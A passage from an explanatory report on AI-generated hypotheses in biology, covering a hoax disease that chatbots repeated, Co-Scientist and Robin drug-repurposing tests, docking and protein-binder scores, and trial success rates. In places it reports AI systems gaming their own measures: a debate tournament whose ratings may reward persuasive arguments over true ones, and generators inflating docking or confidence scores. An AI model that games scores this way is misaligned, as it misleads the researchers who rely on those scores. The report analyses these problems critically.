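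Chatbots nevertheless told users that bixonimania was real. Microsoft Copilot described it as intriguing and relatively rare, and Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. The medical journal *Cureus* published a paper that cited one of the preprints, and later retracted the paper. Several AI systems began giving corrected answers after *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026.

Although a deliberate hoax is not speculation, an honest guess could lose its label in the same way. The signs of the hoax were in the affiliation, the acknowledgements and the funding statement, but the chatbots and the *Cureus* paper repeated only the claim. A sentence near the end of a paper saying that its mechanism is hypothetical could be omitted just as easily. A news story in *Nature* corrected the record on the hoax, but few guesses will get that kind of correction.

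Generated data can also lose their label, with worse consequences. ScienceAlert reports on an article by the computational biologist Thomas Burger, who examined ten possible uses of generative AI in biology. Burger considers using AI output as evidence riskier than using it as an idea for a later experiment. A wrong idea about a drug wastes a test, but if a model fills in missing measurements, its errors become part of the data that researchers use to decide whether the drug works.

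Suppose researchers measure 20 mice and a model generates 60 more with the same average and spread. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, shrinks with the square root of the number of animals, so quadrupling the number halves it. An effect that was 1.2 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.23) is now 2.4 standard errors away (p ≈ 0.02). The result has become statistically significant, although no one has observed anything new. If the dataset does not mark which mice are real, a later analyst cannot undo this.

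Some models supply a warning with their predictions. The AlphaFold 3 paper reports that the model, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can hallucinate structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, and that low confidence scores can alert researchers to this. The warning reaches other people only if whoever shares the predicted shape also shares the scores.

### What authors have to disclose

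No journal, preprint server or research funder appears to require authors to mark which hypotheses an AI system generated, or which of its statements are speculative. Existing rules mostly concern the use of AI in a paper as a whole. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has asked authors since 2023 to disclose whether and how they used AI. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 023* that *The Scholarly Kitchen*, a blog about academic publishing, adopted a policy in August 2026 requiring contributors to state how and when they used AI, and which model.

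A disclosure can meet the rules on AI use and still tell readers little about any particular claim. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) states that its authors used GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 while writing the code and text and interpreting the results, and that they take full responsibility for the paper. The disclosure does not identify which interpretations came from a model. The authors also published complete records of what their AI agents did, which is more than most rules require, but a reader would have to search those records to trace a single idea.

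The closest thing to a rule about hypotheses comes from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers produced largely by AI. Authors had to fill in a checklist on how much AI had contributed to each stage of the research, including developing the hypothesis. Funders may discourage such disclosure. The US National Institutes of Health announced in 2025 that it would not regard applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas, which gives applicants a reason not to disclose where a hypothesis came from.

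A rule that hypotheses be labelled by origin would also solve only part of the problem. A chemist choosing what to test needs to know how much evidence a hypothesis has, whoever proposed it. An AI-generated claim supported by three good experiments needs less caution than a professor's hunch, but a "generated by AI" label would suggest the opposite.

### The cost of hedging everything

One objection to stricter labelling is that AI systems would hedge every sentence. Readers would then stop noticing the hedges, and strong findings would look as doubtful as weak ones.

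The objection is right about blanket hedging. If Kosmos had put "might" in all 102 statements, hedged statements would have been right 79% of the time, the same as the overall average, and the word wouldn't have helped readers identify the less reliable ones. If it had hedged only the 19 syntheses, 58% of the hedged statements would have been right, compared with 84% of the rest. Those hedges would have been useful even though most of the hedged statements were right. Developers can test their own labels with the same comparison. If hedged claims are right as often as unhedged ones, the hedges don't help readers tell which claims are riskier.

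Scoring probabilities also discourages excessive caution. A system that gives a well-established fact a 50% chance receives a Brier penalty of 0.25 for that answer, compared with 0.0001 if it says 99%. Verbal hedges can't be scored this way unless someone assigns a probability to each one.

In most proposals, only a few sentences need a hedge. The liver proposal could read: "The drug blocks the enzyme, which is unusually active in scarred livers. We estimate a 5% chance that the drug reduces scarring. If blocking the enzyme in liver cells has no effect on scarring, the idea is wrong." The first sentence needs no hedge if it links to the two papers that support it.

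## How have AI-proposed mechanisms and reused drugs fared in the laboratory?

Several AI-proposed drugs and mechanisms have passed a first laboratory test, but almost all of these tests used cells in a dish, and each covered only a handful of candidates. Most of the proposals involve drug repurposing, the use of an existing drug against a different disease. Existing drugs are a natural place to start because those that doctors already prescribe have been through safety trials. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) says the hypotheses from the two best-known systems, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, are largely of the form "this drug will work for that".

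### From a research goal to a shortlist

Google released a preprint on Co-Scientist in February 2025, and *Nature* published the final paper in May 2026. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that runs on Gemini 2.0, a model several generations old. A scientist types in a research goal and any constraints, such as considering only approved drugs. One agent then generates hypotheses by reading papers on the web and simulating debates between experts. A second agent discards the obviously flawed hypotheses without looking anything up, then searches the literature to review the rest. It can also split a hypothesis into its assumptions and check each one separately.

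The search lowered the reviewing agent's average novelty score for already published ideas from 6.14 out of 10 to 2.38.

A third agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs, and it compares the leading ones through simulated debates of several turns. Another agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and the new versions compete alongside the originals. The software also summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to every agent's instructions for the next round. The scientist then receives a ranked list and decides what to test. In a study of leukaemia drugs, an expert spent less than an hour on the prompt and about three hours reviewing the results.

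### What an Elo rating measures

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the standard formula for A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the match, A's new rating is R_A + K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. Every hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts at 1,200, so when two new hypotheses meet, each has an expected score of 0.5. With K = 32, a common choice in chess, the winner moves to 1,216 and the loser to 1,184. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time.

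Co-Scientist rates hypotheses in a tournament where a language model picks the winner of each match. Unlike a win in chess, that pick is not an objective result, so a high rating predicts only that the model will keep picking the same hypothesis. The rating is also relative to the other entries, so one hypothesis would finish first even if all of them were false.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as Co-Scientist spent more time on them. The hypotheses may have improved, but the system may also have learned which arguments win debates, because it feeds lessons from earlier debates back into its instructions. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the rating is not the direct target of optimisation. But Yang and Shi's experiment with neural networks showed that an AI judge's ratings can rise while the share of true hypotheses falls by half. Nobody knows how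 many of the hypotheses for the 203 goals were true.

Human opinion offers only weak support for Co-Scientist. Experts ranked its output and that of three ordinary models on 11 goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5, and with 11 goals a difference that small could easily be luck. On a benchmark of difficult science questions with known answers, the reviewing agent separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.651 when it used a search, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Laboratory results are therefore much better evidence about Co-Scientist than its ratings.

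### Leukaemia drugs in cell lines

The largest set of tests concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Gottweis and colleagues used Co-Scientist to search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses across 34 types of cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 highest-ranked suggestions for this leukaemia, favouring drugs that act on several disease pathways and already had some supporting laboratory evidence. Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited leukaemia cells.

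Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, was the most potent. Its IC50, the concentration that inhibits cells by half, was as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines, and much higher in a line of non-leukaemic blood cells. In an earlier phase II trial, however, binimetinib had already shown limited efficacy in leukaemia patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment.

Co-Scientist suggested trying binimetinib in newly diagnosed patients instead. But when the researchers later asked it to weigh clinical factors, it singled out frail patients who had already had many treatments, because the drug avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal medicines. Gottweis and colleagues present this as a success, although the drug had done little for similar patients, and avoiding an interaction makes a drug easier to prescribe without making it more effective.

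Tests on leukaemia cells in a dish also cannot show whether a drug will damage a patient's muscles. Cerivastatin once lowered cholesterol for many patients, but its manufacturer withdrew it in 2001 after deaths from muscle breakdown.

Gottweis and colleagues then gave Co-Scientist the harder task of proposing drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, without feedback while it worked. Experts chose the top three candidates, nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide, and only KIRA6 had a clear effect.

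| Cells | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and TK6, which might leave room for a dose that kills the cancer and spares healthy cells. In two of the other leukaemia lines, though, a dose high enough to inhibit the cancer by half would do more harm to the non-leukaemic cells. KIRA6 is also an experimental compound, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing attractive. The idea was not entirely new either, because others had already explored KIRA6's target in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist's output included this earlier work and rated the hypothesis's novelty as moderate.

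The researchers also tested seven drug combinations in two of the cell lines. Most were synergistic in MOLM-13, meaning the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. In KG-1a, which resists chemotherapy, some combinations were synergistic, but in others the drugs worked against each other.

Four of the eight single drugs passed. Gottweis and colleagues write in a figure caption that laboratory experiments "subsequently verified" all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses, which is true only if "verified" means "tested". The main text is more informative than many success stories because it names the drugs that failed.

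The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether four passes out of eight is better than other drugs would have done. If one in twenty drugs chosen some other way would pass the same test, luck would produce four or more passes in eight less than 0.1% of the time. If one in four would pass, it would happen about 11% of the time. The higher pass rate may be closer to the truth, because many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish and the oncologists picked ones with a plausible mechanism. A few drugs from lower in Co-Scientist's ranking would have made a useful control.

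### Liver scarring and one expert's choices

The liver study by Gary Peltz's group at Stanford compared drugs chosen by Co-Scientist with drugs chosen by Peltz. Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs worked and neither of Peltz's two did, but the comparison is hard to interpret because of how Peltz chose his drugs.

According to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026), Peltz picked his two drugs because they featured prominently in the literature on liver scarring. A drug that has been prominent for years and still isn't a treatment may be unlikely to work. Co-Scientist instead suggested drugs that target enzymes controlling which genes are active. The study therefore compared two strategies as well as a human and an AI, and a specialist in gene regulation might have chosen the same drugs as Co-Scientist.

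It's also unclear how much of the choice was Co-Scientist's. In Google DeepMind's account, Peltz asked for three candidates and tested them. In the *Nature* paper, experts selected three of the top-ranked hypotheses, and Co-Scientist then identified drugs to match. If experts did the selecting, the two successes came from the experts and the software together.

Vorinostat, a cancer drug, had the best result, blocking 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. The test used organoids, small clusters of human liver cells that reproduce some of the organ's structure. This is an advantage because, according to PsyPost, earlier models of the disease do not accurately replicate how scarring develops in a human liver. But organoids have no blood supply or immune system, and they can't show whether a patient could tolerate a cancer drug for the years of treatment that a chronic liver disease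 may require.

Vorinostat was also a known candidate. Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a repost of a *New Scientist* article, includes the criticism that the liver drugs were "nothing new". Google DeepMind concedes that a handful of papers had already linked one of the two successful drugs to liver scarring, but presents this as evidence that Co-Scientist can find rare, useful leads in a large literature. Both descriptions can be right, because a laboratory that had overlooked those papers would still benefit from hearing about the drug, even though it wasn't a new idea.

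### An unpublished answer about superbugs

Co-Scientist's best-known result involved no new experiment. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a protein shell and need a tail to enter a cell. A cf-PICI builds a similar shell but has no tail. Any one phage infects only a narrow range of bacteria, yet cf-PICIs turn up in many species. The team had found, but not yet published, that the shells attach to tails from different phages, and that each kind of tail lets them into different bacteria.

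The researchers already had an unpublished answer, so they could check an AI's hypotheses against it immediately. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first matched the unpublished finding. According to Google DeepMind, Penadés emailed Google to ask whether the system had access to his computer, and learned that it did not.

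One objection is that Co-Scientist didn't need access to the computer, because Penadés's team had published a paper on the same family of elements in 2023 and, Kowatek reports, had given it to the system. The paper's title already states that these elements steal phage tails to spread, though the team had not realised in 2023 how wide a range of tails the elements could use. Penadés replies that the pieces were all in print but scattered, and that Co-Scientist put them together.

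The reply is reasonable, and it also limits the claim. Because the final answer had not leaked, this was a fairer test than a back-test on published results. But the step from "they steal tails" to "they steal tails from many kinds of phage" is small, especially when the question is how the elements reach so many species. Co-Scientist usefully combined known findings in a new way that the team had missed, perhaps because they believed in a limit that did not exist.

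Headlines that contrast two days of computing with a decade of human work are misleading. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* describes a topic the team had pondered for more than ten years, but the college's *'Microbial piracy' uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* dates the discovery of cf-PICIs to 2023, so the specific puzzle was only a year or two old. Much of the human effort also went into experiments, which Co-Scientist's answer would not have replaced. Having that answer earlier might have saved the team time by helping them choose which experiment to do first, if they had picked it over the other four suggestions.

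A single question can't show how often this would work. Researchers would need to pose dozens of questions with unpublished answers and report every result, including failures.

### Robin and the novelty of ripasudil

Robin's first round of tests for dry macular degeneration covered five of its 30 suggestions: exendin-4, fingolimod, the protein MFGE8, Y-27632, and a combination of AICAR and TUDCA. Only Y-27632 was a hit. The preprint by Ghareeb and colleagues reports five drugs in this round and ten in the second, but the launch post by Rodriques and colleagues reports ten in the first. The first-round hit rate is therefore 20% by the preprint's count and 10% by the launch post's.

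Ripasudil performed best of the ten drugs in the second round, but the best of ten noisy measurements usually overstates the true effect, because chance error tends to have helped the top drug rank first. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test other doses and longer exposures to establish that ripasudil works better than Y-27632. They compared the treated cells with cells that received only the solvent. This shows that the drug had an effect, but not that Robin chooses drugs better than a person or a random draw would, because they didn't test drugs chosen in other ways.

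The preprint claims that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. Earlier work came close from several directions:

- Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had already screened compounds for their ability to make the same type of retinal cell swallow more debris, so the strategy was not new.
- One of the papers that Robin read had shown that Y-27632 improves this ability in cells from human donors. The hit from the first round was therefore largely a known result.
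- Researchers had suggested drugs of the same class, ROCK inhibitors, for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina.
- *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, a paper from 2020, had tested ripasudil itself on these retinal cells, and gave macular degeneration as part of the reason for studying them.

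The proposal to use this particular ROCK inhibitor for this form of the disease, because of this effect, may well still be new. But a pharmacologist who knew that Y-27632 worked would probably have thought of trying an approved drug from the same class.

Ghareeb and colleagues would answer that researchers often miss small steps like this for years. They cite dabrafenib, a cancer drug now being repurposed to prevent hearing loss. Researchers understood its action well by 2010, and the benefit for hearing follows from that action, but they found the benefit only ten years later, through a large screen. Ghareeb and colleagues count a delay of 22 years for ketamine and 13 for KarXT, a schizophrenia drug. If the literature contains many such unnoticed links, a system that reliably finds them would be valuable even if none of them was surprising.

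The wording became more careful between the preprint and the journal. "A novel treatment" in the preprint's abstract became "promising therapeutic candidates" in the *Nature* abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026) reproduces. The *Nature* abstract also credits Robin with automating hypothesis generation and data analysis, rather than with all the key intellectual steps of science, as the preprint had. The second change is fair, since people chose which drugs to test, replaced the recommended test material with beads, and wrote the detailed prompts that Robin's data analysis depended on.

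The published study adds a more original suggestion, KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Rodriques and colleagues know of no earlier proposal to treat the disease this way. But no human has taken KL001, so it is much further from use than ripasudil, which has a safety record in the eye.

Even ripasudil is far from being an established treatment for the disease. Doctors give it as drops to lower pressure at the front of the eye, but the cells it would need to reach are at the back. The test lasted only four hours, whereas the disease damages sight over years. Cells that swallow more plastic beads may not clear more of the debris that builds up in an ageing retina, and clearing more debris may not preserve vision.

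### Drug pairs, yeast and repeated DNA

In the 2025 paper *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues used GPT-4 without a team of agents. They asked it for pairs of approved non-cancer drugs that would together attack a breast cancer cell line but spare a non-cancerous breast cell line. Of the 12 pairs they tested, three had higher synergy scores than the positive controls, treatments included as a standard of success. Given these results, GPT-4 proposed four more pairs, three of which had positive synergy scores.

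The increase in hit rate from 25% to 75% is weak evidence that the model learned from the first round. The two figures use different standards, because a pair can have a positive synergy score without beating the controls. Even with the same standard, chance alone would put at least three of the six hits among the last four pairs about 12% of the time.

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues regard such proposals as useful hallucinations, although they had asked for untested ideas and treated the proposals as untested. The positive controls are a better comparison than untreated cells, but they don't show how randomly paired drugs would have done.

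Ross King, a co-author of that paper, also leads a project at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that automates much more of the process. His robot scientist Adam studied yeast genes, and a later one, Eve, screened drugs. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that the team has connected Eve to language models and software for logical reasoning. The new system proposes questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and revises its hypotheses. The study, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*.

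Yeast suits this approach because it grows quickly and biologists know its genes and metabolism unusually well, so a system can test many hypotheses and learn from the failures. The university did not name any of the discoveries in its announcement or report how many hypotheses were tested or rejected. King and his colleague Ievgeniia Tiukova expect such systems to assist scientists for now, not replace them.

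In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new molecular biology laboratory, where agents running on its model Claude read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test them. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that 950 agents searched a library of millions of DNA sequences and after 21 hours found a repeating pattern near a known enzyme. Anthropic says nobody had described this particular pattern before and compares it to the repeats that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR.

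Some biologists were annoyed, and one wrote in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed the post. Critics also pointed to earlier research and accused Anthropic of exaggeration. The comparison with CRISPR invites misunderstanding because scientists noticed the CRISPR repeats in the 1980s, but it took decades of further work to show that bacteria use them against viruses and that people could use the system to edit genes.

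Anyone with the same sequences can easily confirm that the repeats exist, but the hypothesis that they do something interesting is speculation until someone works out what the enzyme does with them. It would also help to know how often similar repeats occur near other enzymes, a comparison like the one Nusrat and Nusrat made with random genes. A search of millions of sequences will find many unusual patterns, and most may have no function. Still, narrowing millions of sequences down to one worth studying can save a laboratory a lot of time.

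### Hit rates and replication

The hit rates from these studies can't be pooled, because each used a different definition of success.

| Proposals | Tested | Passed | What counted as passing | Other choices in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, first set | 5 | 3 | Inhibited leukaemia cells | None |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, no earlier evidence | 3 | 1 | Inhibited leukaemia cells | None |
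| Co-Scientist, liver scarring | 3 | 2 | Reduced scarring without toxicity | Two drugs chosen by Peltz, neither of which worked |
| Robin, first round | 5 | 1 | Increased uptake of beads | None |
| GPT-4, first round | 12 | 3 | More synergy than the positive controls | Positive controls |
| GPT-4, second round | 4 | 3 | Any positive synergy | None |

The teams that made the original claims also ran nearly all the repeats behind these results. Gottweis and colleagues state that every attempt at replication succeeded, but they mean their own repeats, three for each leukaemia experiment. Those repeats guard against a careless measurement but not against a faulty batch of cells or a quirk of one laboratory's method, which a second laboratory might expose.

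The best independent evidence for several of the proposals is older than the proposals. Another group had shown that Y-27632 works in retinal cells before Robin suggested it, and other papers had already linked one of the liver drugs to scarring. This earlier evidence makes the hits more credible, but it also makes them less of a discovery. The tail-stealing mechanism is an exception, because the Imperial team established it by experiment without Co-Scientist's help, and Co-Scientist proposed it without seeing their result.

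No patient has yet benefited from any of these proposals. There is more data on how often laboratory hits go on to succeed in trials for newly designed molecules than for repurposed drugs. To check whether a system's picks beat chance, a laboratory could test 30 of them alongside 30 drugs drawn at random from the same library, without telling the people who run the assay which are which. If nine of the system's picks and three of the random drugs passed, luck alone would produce a lead at least that large about 5% of the time.

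## How well do computed scores predict which new molecules will work?

Researchers who want to reuse an existing drug can look up what it did in patients, but nobody has measured anything about a molecule that a model has just designed. A laboratory therefore has to use computed scores to decide whether to make it. For proteins, designs chosen using the best scores bind their target much more often than designs chosen at random, although success rates vary enormously between targets. So far, only trials have shown whether binding a target helps patients.

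### Docking, toxicity and synthesis

A docking program tries a molecule in many positions within a protein's pocket and estimates how strongly the two attract at each one. A good score means the program found at least one position where they fit well. The estimate is rough because most programs hold the protein nearly rigid and treat the surrounding water crudely to get through large collections quickly. Larger molecules touch more of the pocket and tend to score better for that reason alone. A generative model rewarded for docking scores can therefore raise them by adding bulky, greasy groups, which make a molecule hard to dissolve and likely to stick to other proteins.

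Large searches make these errors worse. If a program wrongly gives an excellent score to one molecule in a million, a search of 4 billion molecules will produce about 4,000 false leads. These may easily outnumber the real leads at the top of the list.

Toxicity models learn from tested compounds to estimate the chance that a new one will, for example, damage the liver or disturb the heartbeat. A low predicted risk means that the molecule looks more like the compounds that passed than the ones that failed. A generator that learns to avoid every fragment associated with harm may substitute one that appears nowhere in the training data. The predicted risk then falls because the model has no data on the new fragment, and the molecule may be no safer.

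The simplest scores for ease of synthesis reward fragments that are common in known compounds and penalise complications such as fused rings. A good score means the molecule resembles molecules chemists have already made. But a generator can join common fragments in a way that no known reaction can achieve. Software that plans the whole synthesis is a stricter check, though the planned steps may still fail in the lab.

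### A blind test on a hard target

The Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-Finding Experiments, or CACHE, makes teams commit to their chosen molecules before anyone tests them. Its first challenge asked 23 teams for small molecules that bind a cavity in LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. Nobody had reported a molecule that binds there. Steinmann Group's *CACHE Challenge #1* (2024), by one of the teams, adds that the only available structure showed the cavity empty and that the site looked unpromising for drugs.

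Each team could choose up to 100 commercially available compounds, and together they chose 1,955, according to preliminary results from CACHE (2023). In the first assay, 73 of these (3.7%) bound the protein. After a second round with related compounds, two different assays confirmed binding for seven families of molecules, all of which bound much more weakly than a typical drug.

*In silico screening of LRRK2 WDR domain inhibitors* describes the method behind one of the winning entries. The team docked 4.1 billion molecules with help from a neural network, ran slower simulations of binding energy for 793, and chose 76 to test. The supplier managed to make 59 of them, and five were hits. The team reports a hit rate of 8.5%, based on those 59, but counting the 17 molecules that never reached the assay lowers it to 6.6%.

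Either figure is above the challenge average, but five hits are not many. A team with an average success rate of 3.7% would get five or more from 59 compounds about 7% of the time, and with 23 teams it would not be surprising if at least one did so by luck. *Functionally active modulators targeting the LRRK2 WD40 repeat domain* (2025) reports that another team confirmed 8 of 84 compounds over two screening rounds, so its total isn't directly comparable with the winners' first-round result.

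### Confidence scores for proteins

Protein designers have better scores, thanks to programs such as AlphaFold that predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Many designs are binders, small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target. The designer gives the program the sequences of both proteins and checks its confidence score for the complex they form. *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design* distinguishes confidence, the model's own estimate of its reliability, from accuracy, which is agreement with an experimentally determined structure.

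Several scores are in common use:

- pLDDT, from 0 to 100, measures confidence in the local shape around each amino acid.
- PAE is the predicted error, in ångströms, in the position of one amino acid relative to another. Its average across the two proteins is called ipAE.
- ipTM, from 0 to 1, measures confidence in how the two proteins sit relative to each other.
- ipSAE, also from 0 to 1, uses only pairs of amino acids across the two proteins whose PAE is low, so that a floppy tail far from the point of contact doesn't lower the score.

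For ipSAE, each pair contributes 1/(1 + (PAE/d₀)²), where the distance d₀ depends on how many amino acids are involved. A pair with no predicted error contributes 1, and one whose error equals d₀ contributes 0.5. The software averages these contributions for each amino acid in one protein, takes the highest average, and then does the same for the other protein. Designers often use the lower of the two results.

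A high pLDDT is weak evidence of binding. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* examined failed designs against the virus that causes COVID-19. Their average pLDDT was 90 to 93, similar to that of successful binders from an earlier project. The failed proteins probably folded as intended but still didn't bind.

Scores for the complex are more relevant, but a generator can exploit them too, especially if the same program guides the design and then scores it. *Peptide binder design with inverse folding and protein structure prediction* defines the task as generating a sequence that AlphaFold can predict. By that definition, a sequence counts as a success even if AlphaFold is wrong that it binds. Pass rates also depend on how strict the test is. In *AlphaDesign*, which also designs proteins with AlphaFold, 39.1% of the shorter binders passed a common computational test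 and 6% passed a stricter one, though neither figure is a laboratory hit rate.

Some designs that score well but fail share a recognisable feature. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors*, a study of designed receptors for immune cells, found that the popular program RFdiffusion produced binders with an excess of alanine, an amino acid with a very small side chain. The paper suggests that this leaves the contact surface poorly packed, so the proteins bind weakly despite passing the recommended computer checks. Scoring designs with a second program should catch some of these errors, unless it misses the same ones as the first.

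### Which score predicts binding best?

The largest comparison is *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (Overath et al., 2025), a meta-analysis of 3,766 laboratory-tested designs against 15 targets. The researchers predicted the structure of every complex again with several programs and extracted more than 200 features from each. The best single predictor was ipSAE from AlphaFold 3. Its average precision was 1.4 times that of ipAE, a score many designers had been using. Adding physical measures, such as how well the two surfaces fit together, improved the predictions further.

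To calculate average precision, researchers rank the designs from best score to worst. At each design that binds, they find the share of designs up to and including that one that bind, and then they average those shares. If two of four designs bind and they rank first and fourth, the shares are 1.0 and 0.5, so the average precision is 0.75. A random order gives roughly the share of all designs that bind.

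*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reused most of this dataset, taking 3,532 designs against 13 targets, of which 391 (11%) bound. AlphaFold 3 had an average precision of 0.55, and a combination of three newer models reached 0.66. Both are far better than a random ranking, but a laboratory working down either ranking would still make many proteins that don't bind. The combination's advantage is also uncertain (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26).

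The meta-analysis covered designs whose results were already known. Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, then used the combined score in a new experiment. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, worked as agents and designed proteins to bind 16 targets. They chose a binding site on each target, ran open-source design programs, and returned 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign. Two outside laboratories made and measured the proteins without knowing which model had produced them or how it had ranked them. One target clumped in the assay, which left 1,320 designs against 15 targets.

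Of these, 354 (27%) bound. Of the 43 designs ranked first, 21 (49%) bound. If the ranking were useless, a result this good would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 30 designs had already passed a screen, so the comparison probably understates how much the scores helped.

### The target matters as much as the score

The Claude designs bound 14 of the 15 targets, but none bound the fifteenth, a protein called MBP. A known binder did attach to MBP in the same assay, so the target was working. Adaptyv Bio, the Swiss company that measured all of the designs, reports that the cell-free system could produce 95% of them. It also reports that hit rates varied widely between targets, so a design can be easy to make and still be unlikely to bind.

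Success rates for other methods vary just as much. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports rates from 10% to 100%. In *Development of AI-designed protein binders*, a single workflow produced many strong binders for PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system, but fewer for two other proteins found on cancer cells. An average hit rate therefore depends heavily on which targets researchers choose, and they often choose well-studied ones. Computed scores are also hard to compare between studies, because laboratories calculate them in different ways (Liu, Ren and colleagues, *ProtDBench*, 2026).

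Open competitions avoid part of this problem because everyone works on the same target. In 2024 Adaptyv invited designs that bind EGFR, a protein involved in many cancers. According to *Crowdsourced Protein Design*, people submitted more than 1,800 designs and the company tested 601. Binding strength was measured by K_D, the concentration at which half the binding sites are occupied, so a lower K_D means tighter binding. The best design that modified an existing binder had a K_D of 1.21 nanomolar. The best design made from scratch, the more novel approach, had a K_D of 82 nanomolar, which is about 68 times weaker.

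Cradle's *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity* reports that only two of 400 designs tested in Adaptyv Bio's EGFR competition beat cetuximab, an approved cancer drug. Cradle also entered an optimised design. Adaptyv assessed the first round's entries by predicted interface error, according to its *egfr_competition_1*. Contestants who know the scoring rule have a reason to improve the score even when binding doesn't improve with it.

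A later competition targeted RBX1, part of the machinery that cells use to dispose of proteins. Of 245 designs made from scratch, 9 bound (3.7%), compared with 28 of Claude's 90 (31%). Claude's best design also bound more tightly than the winning entry, at 3.9 nanomolar against 45, when a laboratory measured both on the same plate. But Claude's agents may have had an advantage. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that they had access to the entries in four of the six competitions used for comparison, although they were instructed not to start from existing binders.

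Nobody has determined the structure of any Claude design bound to its target. The measurements show that the proteins bind, but not whether they bind in the predicted place or change what the target does.

### From the laboratory to patients

In human trials, phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe and at what dose, phase II whether it seems to work, and phase III whether it works in a large group. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic count of trial results for AI-discovered drugs. It examined the pipelines of companies built around AI and found high success in phase I and ordinary success in phase II. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the underlying numbers, 21 of 24 drugs in phase I and 4 of 10 in phase II.

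Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a newer estimate from the data company IQVIA. Over the latest three years, AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a phase I success rate of 75%, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI. Phase II success was about the same in both groups. Roland cautions that the number of programmes is relatively small.

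The phase I figures look more or less impressive depending on the baseline. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of AI in cancer research, uses a historical rate of 40% to 65%. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes the general guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which about 70% of drugs move on from phase I.

| Group | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs, Jayatunga and colleagues | 88% (21 of 24) | 40% (4 of 10) |
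| AI-enabled drugs at small companies, Roland | 75% | Similar to peers |
| All drugs, FDA guide | About 70% | About 33% |

The 95% interval for 21 out of 24 runs from about 69% to 96%, so the advantage over the FDA's figure could be luck. For 4 out of 10, the interval runs from 17% to 69%, so AI drugs could be doing much better or much worse than others in phase II.

More results should follow. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), Haque and Sai-Palm's *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* counted 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials by December 2025. Of these, 60 had completed phase I and only 8 had completed phase II. These figures can't be turned into success rates, because a drug can complete a trial without succeeding in it.

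### Safe drugs and wrong hypotheses

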